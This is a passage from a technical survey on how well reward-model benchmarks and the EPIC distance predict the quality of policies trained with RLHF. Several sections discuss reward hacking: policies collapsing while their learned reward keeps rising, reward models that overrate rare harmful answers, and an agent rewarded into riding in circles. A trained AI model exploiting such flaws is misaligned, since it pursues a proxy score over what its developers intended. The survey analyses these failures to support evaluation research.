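The last two columns average different evaluations, so scores can be compared within each column but not between them. In the first row, a 19-point gap on the benchmark made almost no difference to the trained policy. The best policy in the table, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.6.

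The correlation for training therefore depends heavily on which reward models are in the sample. Over the 12 runs in the first two rows, the published figures give a Pearson correlation of 0.88, but this falls to −0.26 without the three bad reward models. The higher figure is relevant to a developer who wants to avoid a broken reward model. Choosing between two respectable ones is closer to the case without the bad models, where the benchmark gives no useful guidance.

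The last row is the most surprising. One reward model had the highest benchmark score of the 17 (72.9) and the best result in best-of-n selection, yet its policy reached only 54.5, barely above where it started. That reward model was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 3 8B SFT and differs only in later training, so even this fairly small mismatch went with a large loss. Changing the KL penalty did not remove the gap. There are only three such runs, all with the same policy, so they don't show how often the problem occurs elsewhere. The problem must have arisen during training, because these reward models ranked the starting policy's answers well in the best-of-n test.

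Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, chosen over several training settings. A developer could not identify that checkpoint without ground truth. The policies with nearly equal results in the first row may therefore have deteriorated at different rates afterwards.

### Human votes on the trained policies

Frick and colleagues used human votes in place of the gold model. They trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different popular reward model. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored 16 answers, and they paired the highest-scoring answer with another of the 16. They then trained the policy by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained policies and some untrained models.

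The untrained model scored 1178 on the site's rating scale, and the trained policies scored between 1172 and 1216, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement, even though all nine were popular and had done well on the first RewardBench. Their scores on that benchmark correlated negatively with the votes.

Preference Proxy Evaluations found that, among its measures, pairwise accuracy on human votes best predicted the trained policy's score, with an overall Pearson correlation of 0.77. Rank correlation across chatbots had almost no relation to that score. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the chatbots almost exactly as voters did but often disagreed with individual votes, and the policy trained with it scored 1173. Accuracy on checkable answers was a weaker predictor than accuracy on votes, as one would expect when votes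 also define success. InternLM2-20B-Reward was right on 63% of the checkable pairs and InternLM2-7B-Reward on 60%, but the policy trained with the 7B model scored higher, 1204 to 1173.

Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the outcome better than its average score. Giving more weight to the low scores raised the correlation for accuracy from 0.77 to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain. This is plausible, but with only nine policies, the increase is far too small to support the idea by itself.

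DPO is also a less demanding test than PPO, because the reward model labels one fixed set of answers from the untrained policy and never scores what the policy writes later. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about errors that appear only after the policy has changed.

### Benchmarks that claim better prediction

Several newer benchmarks are designed to predict training results better by testing something more specific. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, which has 8,576 prompts about ten cultures, each with one suitable answer and three unsuitable ones. The researchers trained 17 policies from Tulu 3 8B SFT with GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested them on three sets of cultural questions. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results,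 which corresponds to a correlation above 0.77. Scores on a translated version of the first RewardBench explained less than 10%.

This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that a test predicts best on its own subject. But part of the agreement may come from GPT-4o, which helped write CARB's prompts and also rated the policies' answers on two of the three sets. Its biases could have influenced both sides of the correlation.

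*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model recognizes what a particular user wants. Each question has two generally good answers, but only one meets that user's stated criteria. The best reward model was right about 76% of the time in its strongest domain. Ma and colleagues report that scores on their benchmark correlate more strongly with the results of both best-of-n sampling and PPO than scores on earlier benchmarks do. They judge the policies by the same kind of personal criteria that define the test's right answers, which favors their benchmark over ones built for general quality. The comparison is still relevant to developers of personalized chatbots.

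*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) claims the largest improvement. It studies generative reward models, which write an explanation before stating which answer is better. Such a model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model and the reference explanation both prefer the same reply to someone upset about a failed presentation, but the model prefers it for its bullet points and the reference for its empathy. The paper counts a judgement as fully correct only if the verdict is right and the explanation matches a reference written by Gemini-3-Pro, which also checks the match.

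A reward model's explanations could matter as well as its accuracy. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, for example 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3. But when their HelpSteer3 verdicts were correct, RRM-32B gave a mismatched explanation 59% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward kept rising.

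Across all the trained policies, the correlation with the final result was between 0.22 and 0.38 for ordinary accuracy and between 0.92 and 0.96 for the stricter score. These figures appear to rest on seven policies, including the collapsed run. For the other six, the published results on HelpSteer3 give correlations of 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score, so most of the gap between the two correlations comes from a single reward model. In a small counterexample among the six, further training of Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone lowered its stricter score from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the resulting policy averaged 59.4 instead of 59.1. Checking explanations is a promising way to detect a reward model that relies on superficial features, but seven policies are too few to establish that it predicts training results almost perfectly.

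### How many policies each correlation rests on

For a correlation with training results, the sample size is the number of trained policies. More test questions or votes make each point more precise but don't add points. The ranges below come from Fisher's approximation, which assumes independent points without extreme outliers, so they are rough and probably too narrow.

| Source | Training method | Trained policies | Correlation | Rough 95% range |
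|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Lai and colleagues, stricter score on HelpSteer3 | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO | 10 | 0.61 | No simple formula |
| Malik and colleagues, all runs | PPO | 17 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
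| Zhang and colleagues | GRPO | 17 | Above 0.77 | 0.46 to 0.91, if 0.77 |

The 90 combinations in the flipped-label experiment all reuse the same ten policies, so they provide much less information than 90 separate training runs would. The 0.72 figure for RewardBench 2 was calculated from the published results and depends mostly on the one reward model that scored 6.1.

With nine policies, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to differ from zero at the usual 5% level. Estimating a correlation of 0.77 to within about 0.1 would take roughly 90 trained policies. Most of these studies also compared several measures or test sets on the same few policies, so their best correlations are probably too high. It is reasonable to conclude that accuracy and training results are usually related, but not that a correlation of 0.77 indicates a better predictor than one of 0.61.

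### When errors are not random noise

Some of the gap between accuracy and results may be ordinary measurement error. To see how much accuracy could reveal in a favourable case, Wen and colleagues considered a reward model whose score is the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Let *d* be the share of the apparent improvement that is real, so that a policy whose reward-model score rises by 1 gains *d* in true reward. Their equations then simplify to

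$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{d}}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 67% means that a quarter of the apparent gain is real, 75% means half, and 90% means about nine tenths. Under these assumptions, a developer needs to know only the accuracy, and more optimization never makes the policy worse. Real reward models did not follow the formula. With one of the ten models as gold, strong optimization hardly ever reduced the gold score, but with another as gold, it reduced the score for nearly every imperfect model, even at similar accuracies. The imperfect models' errors must have been larger on some kinds of answer than on others.

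In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) analyse what can happen when errors are concentrated in this way. They define the test error as the average absolute difference between the reward model's score and the true reward, divided by the range of the true reward. The test distribution sets the weight of each combination of situation and action in this average. They also rescale regret so that the best possible policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1.

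Their positive result is that a small enough error is safe. If the test distribution gives some weight to every action in every situation, then for any regret limit *L* above zero there is an error level that guarantees a regret below *L*. In a post about the paper, Lukas Fluri gives a sufficient condition on the error ε:

$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\text{range of returns}}{\text{range of rewards}} \cdot D_{\min} \cdot L$$

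Here γ is the discount factor and $D_{\min}$ is the weight of the rarest combination in the test distribution. The limit becomes very small when some action is very rare.

The negative result starts from a fixed error bound, ε. If a policy has a regret of at least *L*, and all the actions it takes have a combined probability below ε in the test distribution, then some reward model with an error of at most ε ranks that policy first.

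Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a good one with a true reward of 1 and a bad one with a true reward of 0. In the test distribution, 99% of the answers are good and 1% are bad. A reward model correctly scores the good answer at 1 but scores the bad answer at 1.5. Its average error is only 0.01 × 1.5, or 0.015, but a policy that maximizes the score always gives the bad answer, so its regret is 1, the worst possible.

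A reward model can rank the bad answer at least as high as the good one only if its errors on the two add up to at least 1. The average error is smallest when the whole error falls on the bad answer, which makes up only 1% of test answers, and it is then 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Any average error below 0.01 is therefore safe. (The general formula gives a limit of 0.0071 for *L* = 1, which is too strict by a factor of √2, the most it can be off.) If only one test answer in 100,000 is bad, the safe limit falls to 0.00001. If 10% are bad, it rises to 0.1, and the same error of 0.015 is harmless.

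| Share of bad answers in the test | Largest safe error | Is an error of 0.015 safe? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 0.1 | Yes |
| 1% | below 0.01 | No |
| 0.001% | below 0.00001 | No |

Adding more bad answers to the test works when there are two answers, but fails when there are many different ways to be bad. If there are 100 distinct bad answers, at least one must have a weight of 1% or less, however the tester distributes the weights. A reward model can then overrate that answer and keep its average error at 0.01. Fluri and colleagues prove more generally that if there are at least 1/ε bad policies that share no actions, every test distribution allows large regret. Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space would be so rare in the data that a high score for it would barely affect the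 error.

A KL penalty makes this failure harder to produce but does not rule it out. In the two-answer example, suppose the starting policy gives the bad answer 1% of the time and the penalty is 0.5 per nat. The best policy under the penalized reward then gives the bad answer less than 3% of the time, so the penalty mostly prevents the failure. But if the reward model scores the bad answer at 3.3 instead of 1.5, the best policy gives it half the time, even though the average error on the starting policy's answers is still only 0.033. With a penalty of 0.05, the original score of 1.5 makes the best policy choose the bad answer more than 99% of the time. Fluri and colleagues show that the problem persists under a KL penalty whenever the starting policy gives low enough probability to some bad answer for each prompt.

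These worst-case results show that a reward model can have a small error even when the policy that maximizes it is disastrous, but not that training is likely to produce such a model. Neural networks often generalize better than such analyses require, and Lukas Fluri's post acknowledges that nobody has yet determined how many observed failures have this cause. The trained policy may also never find the answer that the reward model overrates. For a tester, the results mean that a low average error is no evidence about kinds of answer that the test set hardly contains.

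### When an accurate reward model gives too little signal

A policy may also improve too little because training barely changes it. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy gives each of two answers half the time. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Both have perfect accuracy, but the second model's initial gradient towards the better answer is 100 times smaller, so the policy takes 100 times as long to improve at the same learning rate.

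Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation by the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers, which is 0.25 for the first model and 0.000025 for the second. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\left(\text{average variance of the scores}\right)^{-1/3}$$

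Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time 10 times longer. The bound holds for both the reward model's own score and the true reward. For a simplified policy that stores a separate probability for every answer, training can provably be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model only has to score one good answer much higher than all the others.

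In the two-answer case, multiplying all the scores by 100 would solve the problem. But rescaling doesn't help if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the policy's usual answers and very different scores to answers the policy almost never produces. The scores vary widely overall, yet the policy receives almost no signal. The same reward model could work well with a policy that produces those rare answers more often. For this reason, Razin and colleagues argue that no ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

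The experiments tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a strong public reward model as the true reward. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other systems. A sixth was made from the true reward by compressing the differences between scores while preserving their order, so its accuracy was 100%. All six were put on the same scale, and each was then used to train three policies.

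| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other systems' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other systems' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. Over the first couple of passes through the data, one of the learned models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward, whose variance was only 0.256. After the first pass, the improvement in true reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

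Those correlations come from six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but to train the policy slowly. They demonstrate the mechanism, but as Razin and colleagues note, the negative correlation for accuracy should not be expected elsewhere. High variance doesn't guarantee a better policy either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but the true reward did not rise correspondingly because the model was inaccurate. With longer training, the true reward also levelled off sooner when training used learned reward models than when it used the true reward itself, and could start to fall.

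Slow learning or concentrated errors could explain the poor results in RewardBench 2 when the reward model came from a different lineage. The policy may have learned slowly because the reward model ranked its first answers correctly but separated them too little. Alternatively, the reward model may have overrated answers that appeared only later in training. The average final scores don't distinguish between these explanations, but a developer could do so by comparing the reward model's score with the true reward over the course of training. In the first case the reward model's score hardly rises, and in the second it rises without a matching gain in true reward.

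### Using accuracy as a filter

Accuracy remains a useful first check. Running RewardBench 2 on a reward model with 8 billion parameters takes about eight minutes, far less than a training run, and the three worst models in Malik and colleagues' experiment would all have failed it. Accuracy is a better guide for best-of-n sampling, where it correlates highly with performance across many reward models. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate model is always optimal for this use, because only the order of the scores affects the choice. In their training experiments, policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence, which leaves less opportunity for unexpected behaviour.

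For reinforcement learning, it is sensible to reject reward models with low accuracy and treat the rest as roughly equal until there is other evidence. The right cut-off is uncertain. In the RewardBench 2 runs it would lie between 42 and 50, but only three reward models scored below it, and another policy could need a different value.

The evidence is mixed on whether the test should use the policy's own answers. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit, as doing so changed the correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n sampling and from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. It mattered a great deal in Razin and colleagues' experiments, where the reward models that were most accurate on other systems' answers were among the worst for training. The results probably differ because of how the reward models were made. Randomly flipped labels damage a model's judgement of all answers alike, whereas training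 on other systems' answers leaves it worse at judging the policy's own. A developer rarely knows which case applies, so it is safer to include the policy's own answers, on prompts like those in training, and to record the variance of the scores.

Malik and colleagues recommend using the training data and settings of the top-ranked reward model to train a new one from the same lineage as the policy, rather than downloading the top-ranked model itself. A developer with enough computing power for a few short training runs can then train a policy on each of the two or three best candidates, using tasks with known answers, and compare the results with those of a control policy trained on the true reward.

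## Measuring the distance between two reward functions with EPIC

Held-out accuracy depends on which pairs are in the test set, and it does not measure how far apart the scores are. When the true reward is available as a function, as in a simulator, a tester can compare it with the reward model directly. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance for this purpose called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which runs from 0 to 1. Because EPIC requires no policy training, the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such distances as particularly suitable when a data set includes true rewards.

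### Changes that leave the best policies the same

Two reward functions can produce very different numbers and still favour the same behaviour. Doubling every reward, for example, doubles every policy's return and leaves the policies' order unchanged. Subtracting one function from the other on many transitions (each a state, an action and the state that follows) and averaging the differences is a simple comparison, but it can give a large result for two functions that favour the same behaviour.

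Potential shaping is a less obvious change with the same property. The designer chooses a potential, which is any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. This can speed up learning. For example, if the potential rises as a robot approaches a distant goal, the robot receives some reward for each step toward the goal instead of only at the end.

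The additions don't change the best policies because they cancel over a run. Whatever the robot gains on entering a state, it pays back on leaving. After T steps, the discounted sum of the additions is

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

With a discount factor below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. The second term depends only on the starting state, so every policy that starts there loses the same amount. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case in which the potential is the same in every state.

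Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and that any other addition to the reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a bicycle-riding agent that was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalized for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

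A distance between reward functions should therefore ignore scaling and potential shaping but detect everything else. EPIC does this. Both changes can still matter in training, because shaping affects how quickly a policy learns and scaling changes the balance between the reward and a KL penalty. Two reward functions at distance 0 have the same best policies, but one may be much easier to train on.

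### How the calculation works

The tester first chooses a coverage distribution, which is the set of transitions to compare and the weight of each. EPIC then rewrites both reward functions in a standard form that removes any shaping, and measures how well the results correlate. The first step is called canonicalization:

$$\text{canonical reward} = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar{m}$$

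Here $m(x)$ is the average reward for leaving state $x$, over actions and next states drawn independently at random, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of $m$ over randomly drawn states. The formula takes the reward for a transition, adds $\gamma$ times the average reward for leaving the new state, and subtracts the average reward for leaving the old one. The last term, which contains $\bar{m}$, is the same for every transition.

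This removes shaping because the effects of changing either state's potential cancel out. If a designer raises the potential of the old state by 1, the reward for the transition falls by 1, but so does the average reward for leaving that state, which the formula subtracts. Raising the potential of the new state by 1 increases the reward by γ and reduces the next term by γ.

The second step converts the Pearson correlation ρ between the canonical rewards, weighted by the coverage distribution, into a distance:

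$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfect correlation, 0.71 for no correlation, and 1 for perfect negative correlation. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation. *STARC* (2023) equivalently defines the distance as half the straight-line distance between the two canonical rewards after scaling both to the same length.

Few environments are small enough for exact averages, so a tester usually estimates them from samples:

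1. Draw $N_V$ transitions from the coverage distribution.
2. Draw $N_M$ pairs of a state x and an action u, choosing the state and the action independently.
3. For each transition, calculate the canonical reward under both reward functions, with averages over the pairs in place of the exact ones:

$$R(s,a,s') + \frac{\gamma}{N_M}\sum_{(x,u)}R(s',u,x) - \frac{1}{N_M}\sum_{(x,u)}R(s,u,x)$$

4. Correlate the two lists of canonical rewards, and convert the correlation into a distance.
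5. Repeat with fresh samples to see how much the answer varies.

Step 3 omits the constant term because it does not affect the correlation. Gleave and colleagues set both sample sizes to 32,768 and repeated the calculation 30 times. Comparing five simple reward functions with one another took just under two hours. With samples of 4,096 and three repeats, it took 17 seconds, and the 95% intervals were still at most 0.023 wide. Training policies on the same rewards would have taken over four hours. However, the number of evaluations is roughly the product of the two sample sizes, so even the quick version needs about 17 million per repeat. A short formula can be evaluated that many times easily, but a reward model with billions of parameters would need a lot of compute.

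If a language model's whole answer counts as one action, shaping can only add a number that depends on the prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average score removes that number. Removing it matters because training on pairs of answers leaves it undetermined, and a raw correlation across prompts would count it as error.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two states, A and B, one action, a discount factor of 0.5, and equal weight on all four transitions. The true reward is 1 for arriving at B and 0 for arriving at A. The shaped reward is the true reward plus potential shaping, with a potential of 0 at A and 2 at B. The faulty reward is 1 for moving from A to B and 0 for every other transition, including staying at B.

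| Transition | True reward | Shaping | Shaped reward | Faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B to A | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| B to B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average from A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average from B | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Average of all four | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Without canonicalization, the true and shaped rewards have a correlation of 0.71 and a Pearson distance of 0.38. The faulty reward is 0.46 from the true one, so the harmless shaping looks almost as bad as the real mistake.

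Canonicalization uses the averages in the last three rows. For the shaped reward, the entry for A to B is 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. For the faulty reward, the entry for B to A is 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The same calculation gives the other entries.

| Transition | True, canonical | Shaped, canonical | Faulty, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
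| A to B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| B to A | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| B to B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

The true and shaped columns are now identical, so their EPIC distance is 0. Multiplying the true and faulty columns row by row and adding the products gives 0.25. The square roots of the columns' sums of squares are 1 and 0.559, so the correlation is 0.25/(1 × 0.559), or 0.447. The EPIC distance between the true and faulty columns is therefore √((1 − 0.447)/2), or about 0.53.

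With a single action, a policy has nothing to choose. If there were two actions, "go to A" and "go to B", the distances would be the same, but the mistake would affect behaviour. The best policy under the true reward goes to B and stays there. Under the faulty reward, the best policy goes back and forth, like the bicycle, which reduces the true return from 2 to 1.33 when starting from A.

### What a small distance guarantees

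Gleave and colleagues proved an upper limit on regret for environments with finitely many states and actions. If one policy is the best under the true reward R and another is the best under the reward model, using the second instead of the first loses at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the square root of the average squared true reward. K measures how well the coverage distribution represents what the two policies do. It is the smallest number such that, at every step, neither policy makes any transition with more than K times the probability that the coverage distribution gives it. If the reward model's best policy makes some transition half the time at a given step, and the coverage distribution gives that transition a probability of 0.1%, K is at least 500. If the coverage distribution gives it zero probability, there is no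 valid K and no guarantee.

Weighting every conceivable transition equally always gives a valid K, but K can be very large. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10-by-10 grid where an agent can move only to neighbouring cells. With four actions, there are 40,000 combinations of cell, action and next cell, so K could be as high as 40,000. Only about 400 of these combinations can happen. Spreading the weight over those alone reduces the maximum K to about 400 and makes the limit on regret 100 times tighter.

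Even a good K leaves the limit loose. In the two-state example with two actions, K is 4, and the formula allows a regret of up to 48 for the faulty reward, although the largest possible regret is 2. The distance would have to fall below about 0.022 before the limit ruled anything out, and a discount factor of 0.99 would make the limit 50 times larger. The theorem is still useful because it shows that regret must approach zero as the distance does, if the coverage is adequate. This holds even if the probabilities of moving between states later change, because EPIC doesn't use them. Gleave and colleagues also proved a version for continuous environments, which requires rewards that change gradually.

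Regret can be low even when the EPIC distance is large. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for a small grid, one of which has a "cliff" with a penalty of 4. If the agent always moves where it intends, the two rewards have the same best policies, so the regret is zero even though the EPIC distance is 0.27. If the agent sometimes slips, the reward with the cliff favours a detour with a penalty of 1, and the best policies differ. The distance therefore detects a real difference between the rewards, but that difference may never affect the agent's behaviour. The later STARC distances address this weakness by also giving a lower bound on regret.

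EPIC also satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two reward functions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. This helps when the true reward is hard to evaluate, perhaps because each score needs an expert. The tester can query the true reward enough to build a stand-in that is easier to evaluate and to establish how far apart the two are. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, a reward model that is 0.10 from the stand-in must be between 0.05 and 0.15 from the true reward. The tester can use the same stand-in for any number of reward models, as long as all the distances use the same coverage distribution.

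The saving depends on having measured the 0.05, because a small distance to a gold reward model gives no such guarantee if nobody knows how far that model is from the truth. When there is no true reward at all, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models with one another and trusting the larger clusters, because several methods arrived at a similar result. This is much weaker evidence, since models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

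### Two alternatives to EPIC

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two other distances. Episode return correlation (ERC) adds up each reward function over whole runs and takes the Pearson distance between the totals. It is easy to calculate, and it works even if the true reward is known only for complete runs. If all runs start in the same state, shaping changes every total by about the same amount, so it barely affects the distance.

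ERC can be badly wrong when runs start in different states. The two-state example has four possible endless runs, one for each combination of starting state and the state where the agent then stays. The true returns are 0 and 2 from either starting state, but the shaped returns are 0 and 2 from A and −2 and 0 from B. ERC therefore gives a distance of 0.38 between the two rewards, although they are equivalent. A larger potential can move this distance almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

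The other alternative, nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC), searches for the rescaled and reshaped version of one reward that comes closest to the other. In most environments, this requires training a neural network to represent the potential, and the search may stop at a poor solution. NPEC is also asymmetric, so the distance from one reward to another can differ from the distance back.

In a test where a point moves along a line towards a target, EPIC put two equivalent rewards less than 0.001 apart, while ERC gave 0.56 and NPEC 0.58. NPEC took over eight hours to make the comparisons that EPIC finished in two hours. ERC did better in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 between any reward for running and any reward for backflips, whereas ERC gave a smaller distance when both rewarded the same direction of travel. ERC can therefore usefully supplement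 EPIC, but shaping alone may produce a large ERC distance.

### Four learned rewards in a maze

Gleave and colleagues ran their main experiment in PointMaze, a simulated maze where a point has to get around a wall. They trained four reward models. One learned directly from the true reward's values, and another from comparisons between short stretches of movement. The other two used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a reward from expert demonstrations while training a policy to imitate them. One AIRL reward depended only on the state, and the other on both the state and the action.

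They measured each model's EPIC distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions: the movements of a random policy, those of an expert policy, and a mixture that switched randomly between the two policies. For each reward, they then trained nine new policies in the original maze and nine in a maze with the wall in a different place. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
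|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC ranked the four learned rewards the same way under all three distributions, and no reward's distance changed by as much as a factor of two. ERC and NPEC were less stable. Under random coverage, the NPEC distance from the true reward was 96 times as large for the state-only AIRL reward as for the one learned from comparisons. Under expert coverage, it was only twice as large.

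The companion policies of the two AIRL rewards did well, but new policies trained on those rewards failed. EPIC gave both rewards large distances, so it detected the problem without training a policy. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable only on the movements that the companion policies made. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found similar failures when they reused learned rewards to train new policies.

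The distances also predicted failure in the changed maze, although they were computed from movements in the original one. But the experiment had two good rewards and two bad ones, so it mainly shows that EPIC can separate the two groups. It is much weaker evidence that EPIC can rank similar rewards. In the changed maze, policies trained on the reward learned from comparisons did better than those trained on the true reward, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. The learned reward was probably easier to train on, and EPIC doesn't measure how easy a reward is to train on.

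### Mirage and the choice of coverage

The last row of the table is Mirage, a reward that Gleave and colleagues built to make these distances fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. The spot is far from the start, on the opposite side of the wall, so a random policy rarely gets there and an expert heading for the goal almost never does.

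Under random coverage, Mirage was closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards were. Under expert coverage, its distance was 0.00005, the same as the measured distance between the true reward and itself, which is nonzero only because of sampling error. Yet policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst AIRL reward, so Mirage had an error that neither distance measurement detected.

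Of the seven distributions tested, only the mixture made Mirage's flaw detectable, with a distance of 0.397. The expert policy often carried the point around the wall, and random actions then took it away from the direct path to the goal. Gleave and colleagues also tried four deliberately poor coverage distributions, and Mirage had a lower distance than every learned reward under all of them.

Random coverage gave a fainter sign. The 95% interval for Mirage's distance ran from 0.003 to 0.035, while the interval for the reward learned from values ran from 0.035 to 0.036. An occasional sample must have landed near the spot and changed the result. A distance that varies this much between samples suggests large errors on rare transitions, even if the average is tiny. Expert coverage gave no such sign, because the whole interval was below 0.0001.

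An unsuitable coverage distribution can also make a good reward look bad. When Gleave and colleagues confined a random policy to a small square that excluded the goal, the distance of the reward learned from values rose from 0.036 to 0.705, about the same as that of the state-only AIRL reward. When they drew positions and next positions independently, so that most transitions were impossible jumps, the two good rewards had distances of about 0.4, only slightly below the bad ones at 0.54 and 0.63.

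Gleave and colleagues conclude that coverage should be broad but limited to plausible transitions. The regret bound suggests, more specifically, that coverage should include the places visited by the best policy for the true reward and the best policy for the reward model, because K depends on both. The best policy for Mirage goes to the false goal, which expert coverage almost entirely omits. K is then enormous, so the bound permits a large regret despite the tiny distance.

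A tester can combine transitions from a random policy, an expert and a policy trained briefly on the reward model, then report the distance for each source and for the mixture. If the distances differ greatly, the reward model is wrong in a region that only some of the policies visit. Similar distances are reassuring but not conclusive, because the model could still reward a false goal in a region that none of the policies visited.

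Even with plausible coverage, the calculation includes some impossible transitions, because the averages in canonicalization pair each state with randomly chosen next states, most of which the agent could not reach in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward may give inaccurate values for such transitions because its training data contained none of them. Nyanhongo and colleagues point out that recorded data may contain no reward for these transitions at all.

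### Using EPIC with labelled states

Some testers have labels for individual states instead of a true reward function. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to reward a simulated humanoid for tasks such as kneeling. They had people label a set of states as successful or unsuccessful and measured the EPIC distance between those labels and CLIP's scores.

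This works because, when a reward depends only on the state reached, the average reward for leaving a state is the same for every state. Canonicalization then only subtracts a constant, so the EPIC distance equals the Pearson distance between the original rewards. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses the same shortcut to compare predicted rewards with known measures of progress, averaging the distance over recorded runs.

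Skipping canonicalization is valid only if both rewards depend only on the state reached. If either reward contains shaping, the distance counts the shaping as error, as the raw distance of 0.38 did in the worked example. A reader who sees a published "EPIC distance" should therefore check whether the calculation included canonicalization.

Rocamonde and colleagues tested four sizes of CLIP on the kneeling task. The distance to the human labels fell steadily as the models grew, but the success rate of the trained policies was 0% for the three smaller models and 100% for the largest, with only two training runs per model. The best reward model had the smallest distance, but the steady fall did not show how small the distance had to be for training to succeed.

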